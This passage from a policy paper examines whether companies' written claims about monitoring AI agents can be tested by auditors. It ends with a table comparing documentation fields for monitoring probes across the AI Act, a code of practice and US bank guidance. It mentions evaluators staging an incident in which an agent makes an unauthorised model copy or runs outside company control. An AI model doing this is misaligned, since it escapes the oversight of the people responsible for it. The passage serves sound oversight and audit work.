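A common worry about documentation duties is that companies will produce the required paperwork without improving their monitoring. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) support this worry in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, where they argue that regulators and safety experts assume the existence of monitoring infrastructure that no one has yet built in a mature form. In their example, a bank uses AI agents to sign up new clients. Logging every step would be impractically expensive, the data would be spread across companies that do not share it, and reviewers would face many false alerts. The bank could document all of this well without catching any more failures.

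A written claim gives an outsider something to test. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test its stated claims about monitoring. The first such claim is that monitors cover every setting in which the company uses its models internally. Another is that the monitors would detect an agent that had set up an unauthorised copy of a model or otherwise started running outside the company's control. An evaluator can try to refute the first claim by finding a single unmonitored setting, and the second by staging such an incident. monika_j and Hobbhahn report that a first pilot with OpenAI has been announced.

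This reply works only for claims specific enough to be wrong. Almost no test could disprove "We monitor for cyber misuse", but an auditor could find within the first 100 cases that recall at a given threshold falls short of a stated 90%.

The reply also depends on someone doing the testing. The AI Act is binding but lets the provider of a hiring tool assess itself, while the bank guidance calls for independent challenge but is voluntary. The worry about empty paperwork is therefore strongest for high-risk systems in Europe, unless national authorities use their right to inspect the data.

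### Record fields in three instruments

The table compares the fields of a feature record with the three instruments that describe what to document. "Required" means the text names the kind of fact the field records, in terms that cover a probe. "Implied" means broader wording probably covers it, and "absent" means no wording clearly does. The AI Act column assumes the probe is part of a high-risk system such as the hiring tool. The bank guidance is not binding, so "required" in its column means only that a bank following the guidance would need the entry.

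| Record field | AI Act, high-risk system | Code of practice | US bank guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the probe | Implied | Implied | Required |
| Versions of the model and serving software | Required | Implied | Implied |
| Hook point, combining rule, latent index | Implied | Implied | Implied |
| Training examples and how people labelled them | Required | Absent | Required |
| Threshold and the reason for it | Implied | Implied | Implied |
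| Error rates of the probe itself | Implied | Implied | Required |
| Known weaknesses | Implied | Required | Required |
| Results of steering or ablation | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| File hashes and signatures | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Changes that call for revalidation | Implied | Implied | Implied |
| Scores logged in live use | Implied | Implied | Implied |
| Named owner | Implied | Implied | Required |
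| Independent check of the probe | Absent | Implied | Required |
| Period for keeping the documents | Required | Required | Absent |
| Keeping the model so that others can repeat the tests | Absent | Absent | Absent |
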